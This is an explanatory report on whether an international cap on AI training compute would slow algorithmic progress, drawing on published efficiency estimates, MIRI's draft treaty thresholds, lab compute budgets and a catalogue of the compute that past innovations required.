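# Would an international compute cap itself slow algorithmic progress in AI?

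## Why a compute cap has to fall, and why its own effect on research matters

An international compute cap is a treaty limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. No such treaty exists. Its advocates think that governments may one day want to halt or slow the development of more capable AI, and that inspectors could enforce a limit on computation because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of which sit in a small number of large data centres. But researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same capability with less computation, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models within a few years, and governments would have to lower it to prevent that. How fast they would have to lower it depends on how quickly researchers keep finding better methods under the cap, and the cap itself may well change that pace.

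### What a cap limits

To train a language model, a computer feeds text to a network of adjustable numbers (its parameters), checks the network's guess about the next word against the real one, and nudges the numbers to shrink the error, over and over. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A rule of thumb puts the total at

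C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

*The Closing Window* (2026) is by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development. Under the cap the paper describes, states would forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP (a per-run cap), move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and inspect one another. A treaty could also limit how many AI chips an actor may own or use (a hardware cap).

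A compute cap targets training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Another reason is that a state cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a finished model. Barnett argues that the cap works only if dangerous models require clusters large enough to monitor and the models people can train below the cap stay harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. In the limiting case, a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model, so there is no large cluster to inspect.

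### The arithmetic of a falling cap

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, due to better methods and data. The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which an old method's training compute would have to rise to match the new method's result. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates its compute-equivalent gain over older designs at about 7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 46.

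Now suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g every year. A cap C₀ that only just excludes that capability today must, after t years, stand at

C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

The cap has to fall by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, that is a factor of 3^5 = 243 over five years, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to about 4×10^21. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the same rate in terms of hardware: a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

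*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue if the cap were never lowered. It puts many models on one capability scale and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. It estimates that with constant training compute, better algorithms alone would still have added about 0.3 points a year (the range is 0.1 to 0.5). On those numbers, a frozen cap would remove a little under half of the progress. That assumes better methods would keep arriving at the old pace, which is in doubt.

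### How fast has g been?

The most commonly quoted estimate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted the next word in standard test texts. Then they fitted a formula that estimates a model's error from its size, its data and its publication date. According to the date term, the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7× reduction each year, which people round up to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes everything developers do to the model afterwards.

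The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. The confidence interval just quoted converts to 1.8–6.3× a year, so the report's range is presumably the same interval and shouldn't count as a separate estimate.

Newer estimates are higher. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues puts the figure at about 6× a year. It estimates how much extra compute improves capability when algorithms and data stay the same, then attributes the remaining improvement to better algorithms and data. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, had enough data for the first step, and twelve models are little evidence on which to base a treaty. The estimate is 5× a year using the first family, 4× using the second and 20× using the third. Including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×.

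Anson Ho, first author on both papers, reviewed the published estimates in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, including gains from post-training (the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason at length). He cautions that this guess is partly arbitrary. He also reports a criticism from the researcher Parker Whitfill that one of his papers assumed all developers have equally good software at any moment. Dropping that assumption could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower. But OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard exam-style test, which implies 2–5× a year.

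A few other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But that rate is for running models, which a training cap does not limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement between the training and running rates as support for both.

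MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher, is at the top of the range. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the smallest training run that reached a given capability score had shrunk. The median across several scores is 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, is about 60× a year.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Factor per year | A 10^24 FLOP cap after five years |
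|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training to a fixed text-prediction error | 3× | 4×10^21 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a fixed score across many benchmarks | 6× | 1×10^20 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, post-training included | 10× | 1×10^19 |
| MIRI, median | The smallest run that reaches a fixed score | 16× | 1×10^18 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60× | 1×10^15 |

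The bottom row shows why these rates can't be extrapolated indefinitely. A modern AI chip performs 10^15 FLOP in about a second, and it is not credible that this would be enough to reproduce a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP. The rates come from only two or three years of data. Even for the slower 2024 trend, Ho and colleagues cautioned that the implied gain for 2014–2023, about 22,000-fold, is not directly observed in their data.

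### The cost of catching up

Scher's number differs from the others partly because it measures what he calls catch-up progress, or how soon someone can reach an existing capability with less compute than it first took. The alternative is to measure progress at the frontier, meaning how much algorithmic improvements add to the best models as their compute grows.

Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for a cap. Treaty negotiators choose a capability to keep out of reach and set the cap below the compute it requires. The cap fails if anyone, anywhere, reaches that capability with a run small enough to stay under it. How good the best models would have become with ever larger runs doesn't matter here, because the treaty forbids those runs.

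The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on how it is measured, even within one dataset. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Progress common to all developers cut the compute needed for a given test score by 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, which is 3× or 4× a year. But the compute used by the smallest training run to reach a fixed, rather low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, those drops equal about 6× and 60× a year.

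Much of the gap may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Some researchers exclude distilled models when they measure algorithmic progress. For a cap, that would be a mistake, because existing models stay in use under the regime Barnett describes, and developers could train models below the cap on their output.

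Critics of the 60× figure said that it depended on a few inefficient models. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used so much compute to reach their scores that any competent successor looks far more efficient. When Scher excluded both models, the weighted average fell to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. A more serious problem is that the estimates for individual capability scores range from 2× to 30,000× a year. Developers have also learned to train for the tests, which makes recent models look more capable than they are. In addition, recent models often reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Some people may not count this as progress in training, but a cap on training compute does not limit it, so it still weakens the cap.

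Distillation requires a model that already has the capability, however, so catch-up rates overstate the danger if the treaty is meant to exclude a capability that no model has yet. The slower estimates deserve more weight in that case. For capabilities that existing models already have, 3× a year is probably too low, and something around 10× looks like a safer planning figure.

### Would these rates survive a cap?

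All of them come from a period when the inputs to AI research were growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5× a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew 2–3× a year between 2023 and 2025, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3× a year. They also point out that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort, because ideas get harder to find. If AI is like that, g stayed constant because inputs were soaring, and a cap that stops inputs from growing will lower g.

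A modest error in predicting how much the cap will slow algorithmic progress compounds each year. Suppose negotiators expect the cap to slow progress from 3× to 2× a year and lower it on that schedule. After five years it stands at 3×10^22 FLOP. If progress in fact continued at 3×, the cap should be at 4×10^21, so it is nearly eight times too high. If the cap instead falls faster than necessary, it will shut down harmless work.

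One view is that the cap would slow efficiency research a lot. Testing new methods takes compute, and many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Some of the most valuable methods may help only in large runs. For example, training a model to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time with one as weak as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Without large runs, researchers could neither find such methods nor benefit from them. Investors who funded the research in the hope of bigger models would put their money elsewhere.

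The other expectation is that the research would continue at small scale. A per-run cap allows any number of training runs below the limit. Ho suspects that better data produced most of the recent gains, and improving data may not require big runs at all. He also notes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. If developers couldn't scale up, efficiency would be their only way to get ahead, and all the talented people who now work on scaling would have a reason to switch to it. AI systems could also do a growing share of the research.

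Both stories are plausible, and choosing between them is an empirical matter. We need to estimate how much of researchers' current compute the cap would take away, how much compute past innovations needed, and whether their gains shrink in small models. We also need to estimate how research speed would respond to losing experiment compute (compute used to try out ideas), allowing for staff, AI systems that do research, and funding. The experiences of Chinese AI developers under American chip export controls and nuclear weapons designers under test bans provide a historical check. A treaty might also restrict efficiency research or its publication, which would slow progress further by an amount that needs its own estimate. The value of g in the schedule depends on all of these estimates.

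## Identify which compute the cap takes from researchers

People use "compute cap" for at least four different measures, and each takes something different away from researchers. Suppose a developer's chips perform R useful operations per second. In a year, which has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, they supply

B = R × 3.15×10^7 FLOP.

A developer that spends B FLOP on experiments of s FLOP each can run B/s of them. A cap can limit s, limit B, or only stop B from growing.

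A per-run cap limits s and leaves B alone.

A periodic FLOP budget gives each actor an allowance of training compute for a fixed period, such as a year. Researchers can divide the allowance among many small experiments or a few large ones, or use it all on a single run.

A hardware cap also limits the yearly total, because it limits R. Chips that serve customers count towards the cap too, so research competes with the company's own products for chips. The cap limits the size of a training run only by how long people are willing to wait, since a run that lasts ten times as long can use ten times the compute.

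The fourth measure is a halt to growth in the total stock of AI chips. On the day it starts, nobody loses anything.

| Measure | Size of one experiment | Number of experiments | Total experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | Limited | Not limited | Unchanged, possibly higher |
| Yearly FLOP budget per actor | At most the whole budget | Limited, and lower if runs are large | At most the budget |
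| Hardware cap | Limited by how long a run may take | Limited | Lower, if the cap is below current holdings |
| Halt to chip growth | About as now | About as now | Stops growing for the world as a whole |

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal so far and includes a full treaty text. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars.

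Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the treaty's technical body may monitor and pause them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP.

Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must keep it in a declared facility, and governments must register it within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running in a fast low-precision format at half its peak speed, needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An actor may own any number of chips in declared facilities, so the rule does not cap hardware. Chip factories may keep producing, although the treaty's governing council can limit their yearly output.

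So the draft is mainly a per-run cap. But for someone who wants to test a new training method, the cap is much lower than 10^24. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so new methods can't legally go into them until the technical body adds them. The largest unapproved experiment is therefore a hundred times smaller than the headline limit. (The draft also bans much research into more efficient training outright, and the effect of that ban needs its own estimate.)

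The draft treaty's definition of a training run also includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which researchers train many copies of a model with different settings to see which works best. If inspectors add those copies together, 200 trials of 10^22 FLOP each make up one run of 2×10^24 FLOP, which the treaty prohibits. The draft doesn't explain how to tell a single search from 200 separate experiments. On a strict reading, the treaty would limit the number of experiments as well as their size.

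Enforcement could take away even more compute. If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off. The technical body may also restrict the connections between chips. At present, chips restricted this way could run finished models but not train large ones, so researchers would lose them for most training experiments, whatever the FLOP thresholds are.

### How many experiments fit below the line

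The effect of a per-run cap on its own is easier to calculate. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format, and in practice a training run might get about 40% of that, or 4×10^14. A cluster of 100,000 then performs 4×10^19 useful operations per second. It finishes a run of 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / (4×10^19) = 25,000 seconds,

which is about seven hours. Some 1,260 such runs fit in a year.

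A developer would probably divide the cluster among several small runs at a time, because coordinating all the chips on one small run wastes much of their speed. It could split them into 100 groups of 1,000. Each run would then take 29 days, and the yearly total would be the same.

A cluster of this size is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the speed assumed above, that much chip time would be enough for 120 to 570 runs at the 10^24 limit.

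OpenAI has far more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training. Half of 1.7 million chips, working at the same useful speed, could complete about 11,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, or more than a million runs of 10^22 FLOP. No laboratory has the staff to design a million experiments and interpret the results. A per-run cap therefore bans large experiments without making smaller ones scarce.

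### How laboratories divide their compute

If developers can no longer do giant runs, they can use those chips for experiments instead. The amount this adds to experiments depends on the share of compute that giant runs use now, which is smaller than one might expect.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to running experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. These figures are rough because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI's accounts spread research spending over two years.

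Two smaller Chinese developers later disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong, which allowed a comparison with OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the disclosures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Still, the finding that final runs are a minority of the spending at all three companies looks solid.

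If a per-run cap ruled out all of these final runs and the companies moved the money to experiments, experiment compute would rise by about 11% at OpenAI, 14% at Z.ai and 29% at MiniMax. Denain and Wu caution that they measured money, not operations, and that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do. This hardly affects the calculation, because chips moved to experiments would presumably be just as busy as those already there.

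The increase is also an upper bound because some final runs of small models would fit under the cap and so free no compute. Some of today's experiments, such as large trials before a final run, must already exceed 10^24 FLOP, but outsiders don't know what share of experimental compute they use. Researchers would have to replace those trials with smaller ones, which would change the kind of experiment they can do without reducing the compute they have.

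The newest figures on how companies split compute between research and customers suggest that research still gets at least half. OpenAI's cloud bill grew from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so its research compute grew a lot even if research got only half. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of this served paying customers and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the 66%, so there is no estimate for its final training runs to compare with OpenAI's.

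The compute freed by a cap might not go to research. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that it could move chips to experiments quickly. But Tom's Hardware also quotes the company as saying that it has long had more customer demand than it could serve, so under a cap it might well use the spare chips to serve more customers with its existing models. Compute for experiments could therefore rise slightly or stay about the same. A large fall would need some other cause, such as investors leaving or inspectors switching clusters off.

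### A lower level or an end to growth

If a measure does reduce total compute, its effect depends heavily on whether it cuts the total once or stops it from growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

If a developer whose compute grows 4× a year loses half of its chips and then resumes growing at the old rate, it regains its former level in six months but stays six months behind where it would have been. After a tenfold cut, it stays 20 months behind. If the developer instead keeps all of its chips but cannot add any, it has a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, a sixteenth after two, and 1/64 after three. This freeze leaves it with more compute than the tenfold cut would for the first 20 months,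 and with less after that, by a growing margin.

The developer whose compute stock is frozen can still run as many experiments each year as before, so research doesn't stop. Whether it slows depends on whether ideas get harder to find.

A freeze on the world's total stock of chips would still let leading developers grow for a while by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together had probably less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and the like. If OpenAI bought all the compute it didn't already have, its compute would grow 7- to 10-fold, which is around a year and a half of growth at its recent pace. A treaty that froze each actor's holdings would prevent this kind of growth.

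Freezing spending on chips would be looser still, because new purchases add to the chips already in use and each dollar has tended to buy about 30% more computing power every year. A ban on making new chips, by contrast, would become a deep cut as old ones wore out, since AI chips typically last only a few years. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, any limit on production should therefore allow for replacements and a modest expansion. If the council set no limit on production, the number of experiments that fit below the line would keep rising.

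### Matching the estimate to the cap

A slowdown estimated for a loss of total compute should not be applied to a cap that limits only single runs, because a laboratory under such a cap keeps all its chips. To use invented numbers, an economist might find that a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its chips would improve its algorithms at half the speed. If a treaty then lowered the largest permitted run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, someone might mistake this for two tenfold cuts in total compute, apply the economist's result twice, and predict that progress would fall to a quarter of its old speed.

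A company's total compute can grow while its training runs get smaller. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion over the same period. The size of OpenAI's largest run would therefore have been a misleading measure of its research capacity.

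An estimate based on total compute suits a hardware cap, or a yearly budget set below what the actor uses now. A per-run cap slows research by blocking experiments that are informative only above the cap. If runs of 10^22 FLOP are enough to show that most useful methods work, MIRI's thresholds alone would slow efficiency research very little. But if many of these methods can be shown to work only in runs above 10^24 FLOP, the cap could slow research severely even with every chip still in use.

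## Count how much compute past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first attempt to count how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind current language models. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations Barnett examined. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. MIRI presents the paper as initial work, and a count of published experiments is not enough to support his conclusion.

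### How the catalogue works

Barnett started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. Both build on earlier versions, so he reviewed five models. He listed the pre-training innovations that the developers said they used, or cited as inspiration for something they used. This excludes ideas that are widely cited but that nobody uses in training.

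For each innovation, he estimated the compute used for every model in the original paper's experiments and added up the results. Where the paper described the chips, he also worked out their combined peak speed. Some researchers sent him figures directly.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways to do mathematically equivalent calculations. Researchers can test such a method with a few steps of training instead of training a whole model, because the result will be the same as before. But they may need a lot of chips for those few steps.

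Six entries give an idea of the range. The last column converts the peak speed of the researchers' hardware into a number of H100s.

| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP in the paper | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the network | 4×10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW (2017) | Decides how far to adjust each parameter after an error | 1.8×10^19 | 0.3 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
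| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the step in which a transformer relates words to one another | 6.2×10^20 | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divide a compute budget between parameters and data | 1.05×10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-head Latent Attention (2024) | Shrinks the memory a model needs for text it has already read | 1.6×10^23 | Not known |

Developing the transformer took very little compute by current standards. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat all the paper's experiments in 28 hours. It could repeat the AdamW experiments in 12 hours and the FlashAttention experiments in 18 days.

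ZeRO involved hardly any training, but it needed a cluster as fast as 50 H100s, because a method for dividing memory among many chips is hard to test on a few. Chinchilla, by contrast, needed a lot of training, because finding out how the best balance of parameters and data changes with scale meant training and comparing many models of different sizes.

The published experiments for all 36 innovations used about 1.5×10^24 FLOP in total, half of what DeepSeek used for the final training of V3. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run them all in about ten hours.

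### What different caps would have allowed

Of the 36 innovations, 18 used no more than 10^21 FLOP, 24 no more than 10^22, 29 no more than 10^23, and all 36 less than 10^24. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words ahead instead of one, used the most compute, at 3.9×10^23 FLOP.

Barnett defines a FLOP cap as a periodic compute budget and gives 10^21 FLOP a month as an example. With that budget, a laboratory could within six months repeat the experiments for any one of the 24 innovations that needed the least compute, but repeating those for Multi-head Latent Attention would take 13 years.

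A per-run cap is much looser, because his figures are totals for whole papers. No paper in the catalogue used 10^24 FLOP in total, so the headline limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP per run, would have blocked none of the experiments. At 10^22, the draft's limit for methods that are not on its approved list, 24 of the 36 would pass even if inspectors counted everything in a paper as one run. Some of the other 12 might pass as well, depending on the size of their largest run, which the catalogue doesn't list.

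Barnett also reports that a hardware cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The data for this are weaker, because only 23 entries have a hardware figure. Thirteen of them fit within eight H100s, and a fourteenth is almost exactly at that limit. But the entries without a figure include ten of the 12 that used more than 10^22 FLOP, and their teams probably had far more than eight chips.

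On the other hand, people can run their chips for longer. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed perform about 10^23 FLOP a year, so a team could use them to perform the operations for any of 29 innovations in a year or less. Running longer doesn't help with methods that require many chips at once. Nine innovations clearly need more than eight chips, but seven of those are techniques for spreading training across a large cluster, which would matter little under a treaty that forbids large clusters.

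A group of eight H100s is also easy to hide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls it effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. MIRI's draft doesn't attempt to find them all, since it requires owners to declare only clusters larger than 16 H100s. Researchers could therefore have done much of the work in the catalogue in places no inspector would visit.

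All of these counts give each innovation the same weight. The available evidence suggests that the half that needed less compute produced a large share of the progress, so equal weighting probably doesn't mislead badly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 88% of the gains it reconstructs up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule. A total budget of 10^22 FLOP would have stopped the Chinchilla experiments. But the transformer, by far the more valuable of the two on the paper's estimates, is among the innovations in the catalogue that needed the least compute.

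### Newer innovations used more compute

Compute use per innovation has risen steeply over time, which the averages don't show. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, Barnett finds that total FLOP rose 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware speed rose 2.14× a year (1.44 to 2.76). Over the same period, a dollar bought only about 1.3× as much computing power each year as the year before, so cheaper chips explain little of the growth, and researchers' spending on compute per innovation must have nearly doubled every year.

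If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will use 10^24 FLOP in total and the median hardware will be as fast as about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at these levels might then slow progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A falling cap would meet the rising trend sooner. If it limited total compute and not just single runs, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and falls threefold a year would do so within about a year.

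The trend, projected backwards, passes a limit of 10^22 FLOP around 2023. This is consistent with the individual innovations, since only five of the 28 from before 2024 used more than 10^22 FLOP, while seven of the eight from 2024 did. The result that half of the innovations fit under a low cap therefore mostly reflects earlier years.

Some of the jump comes from how Barnett chose the entries. Six of the eight innovations from 2024 come from the companies whose models he examined, five from DeepSeek and one from Meta. Such companies have plenty of compute and naturally cite their own experiments. Two of the eight are DeepSeek's repeat tests of ideas that other researchers had published. Researchers have also had years to test older innovations from outside these companies, while an idea published in 2024 that needed little compute had only months to get into either model.

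The trend also reflects how much compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. Barnett finds that teams with faster hardware used more operations. If researchers run bigger experiments just because they have bigger clusters, the growth is weak evidence of what a cap would prevent. He expects that researchers short of compute would test ideas at smaller scale and abandon unpromising runs earlier. They might also turn to methods that need little compute to develop and that suit small models.

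That is plausible, but we can't estimate from the catalogue how much compute they could save. It covers a period when the leading laboratories had relatively abundant compute, so the researchers had little reason to find out how small an experiment could be.

### The experiments that papers leave out

Researchers usually publish what worked, so the figures leave out failed ideas, preliminary tests and much of the search for good settings. Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed.

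Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the compute used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Experiments, searches and failed runs took 6.85 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%. That is 4.6 hours of development for every hour of final training. An earlier study of similar models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), put the footprint of development at only about half that of training. The 82% is in line with Denain and Wu's figures, which imply that 77–90% of research compute spending goes to everything except final runs.

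Those ratios describe building a model, so they are only a rough guide to inventing a method. A survey gives more direct evidence about papers. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked first authors how many GPUs they had used and compared the answers with what 140 of their papers stated. In 46% of cases the authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% they said they had used fewer. Some said they had run experiments that were left out of the final version.

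Suppose the true total for every innovation was 10 or 100 times the published total. The table shows how many of the 36 innovations would still have fit within a budget for total compute, assuming the nine negligible entries stay negligible.

| Budget for total compute | Published totals | Totals 10 times higher | Totals 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 18 | 14 |
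| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 24 | 18 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 29 | 24 |

A tenfold error in the compute estimates would remove four to seven innovations from the count, so even large errors don't change it much. Correcting for failed experiments matters even less under a per-run cap, because a hundred failed experiments are still a hundred separate runs.

Closed laboratories are a bigger problem for the catalogue, because they publish little about how they work. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. At $2 per H100-hour and the chip speed used above, this would buy around 3×10^27 FLOP, about 2,000 times the total for Barnett's catalogue. Even if only a tenth of that compute went to experiments, it would be about 200 times the catalogue's total.

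This gap is hard to interpret. Perhaps OpenAI's large experiments produce valuable methods that are never published, in which case a count of published papers misses most of what a cap could take away. Or perhaps the company experiments freely because it has the compute, and would find most of the same methods with far less. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research. Barnett's catalogue doesn't settle the question either, which is the main reason to treat his conclusion with caution.

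### Who comes up with the ideas

Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations. Academic groups produced the other seven, including AdamW, FlashAttention and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens.

This split is surprising, because academics write most of the papers. Hao and colleagues looked at about 6,500 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academic groups wrote 4,851 of them, or about three-quarters, and companies wrote 1,425. But academia accounts for only a fifth of the methods that ended up in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

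The catalogue only partially supports the idea that useful innovations need a company's compute. Twelve of the 29 industrial innovations, including the transformer, used no more than 10^21 FLOP. Another 11 used more than 10^22, compared with one of the seven academic innovations. Companies also have experienced engineers and can try an idea in a large model soon after someone has it. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, which inflates the industrial share.

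A compute cap would hardly affect a typical academic project. In Hao and colleagues' data, about 17% of papers state how many GPUs they used, and the median among those is four. Their survey of authors gave similar results. If many of these papers contain good ideas that nobody has tested in a large model, researchers under a cap would have a stock of them to work through.

### Post-training methods

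Barnett's catalogue covers only pre-training. Post-training has since become a major source of capability, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that succeed.

The available evidence suggests that a per-run cap would not restrict most of this research. In Hao and colleagues' data, papers on pre-training reported significantly more GPUs than papers on post-training or on running finished models. Researchers can also start from an existing model, and MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on it.

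The final preference training and reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 96,561 GPU-hours. Chips run well below peak speed in this kind of training because the model spends most of the time writing out attempts that average more than 10,000 tokens. At 10% of peak speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the total is about 3.4×10^22 FLOP. Both stages together would fit well under the draft's limit.

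A hardware cap would be a bigger obstacle. The same work would take eight H100s more than 16 months, even without trying any alternatives. Morrison and colleagues found that development took over 91% of the GPU-hours in every post-training stage, or at least ten GPU-hours of experiments for each GPU-hour of final training. A team with eight chips would have to use a smaller model. Post-training the 7-billion-parameter version to follow instructions took 4,169 GPU-hours, or about three weeks on eight H100s.

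### From a cheap idea to a large model

Barnett's figures come from the papers that introduced each method. They leave out earlier work that the method drew on and later work that showed it was worth using in a large model. For example, the catalogue lists grouped-query attention at 1.9×10^21 FLOP but doesn't include multi-query attention, the 2019 idea that grouped-query attention generalises. Epoch AI points out that researchers at first tested multi-query attention mainly on small models, where its memory savings hardly mattered, and its value became clear only as models grew.

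The DeepSeek-V3 entries have a similar gap. Barnett estimates that DeepSeek's own work on multi-token prediction took 1.7×10^23 FLOP, which is too little to include training V3 itself. But V3's success is a large part of why other developers now trust the method.

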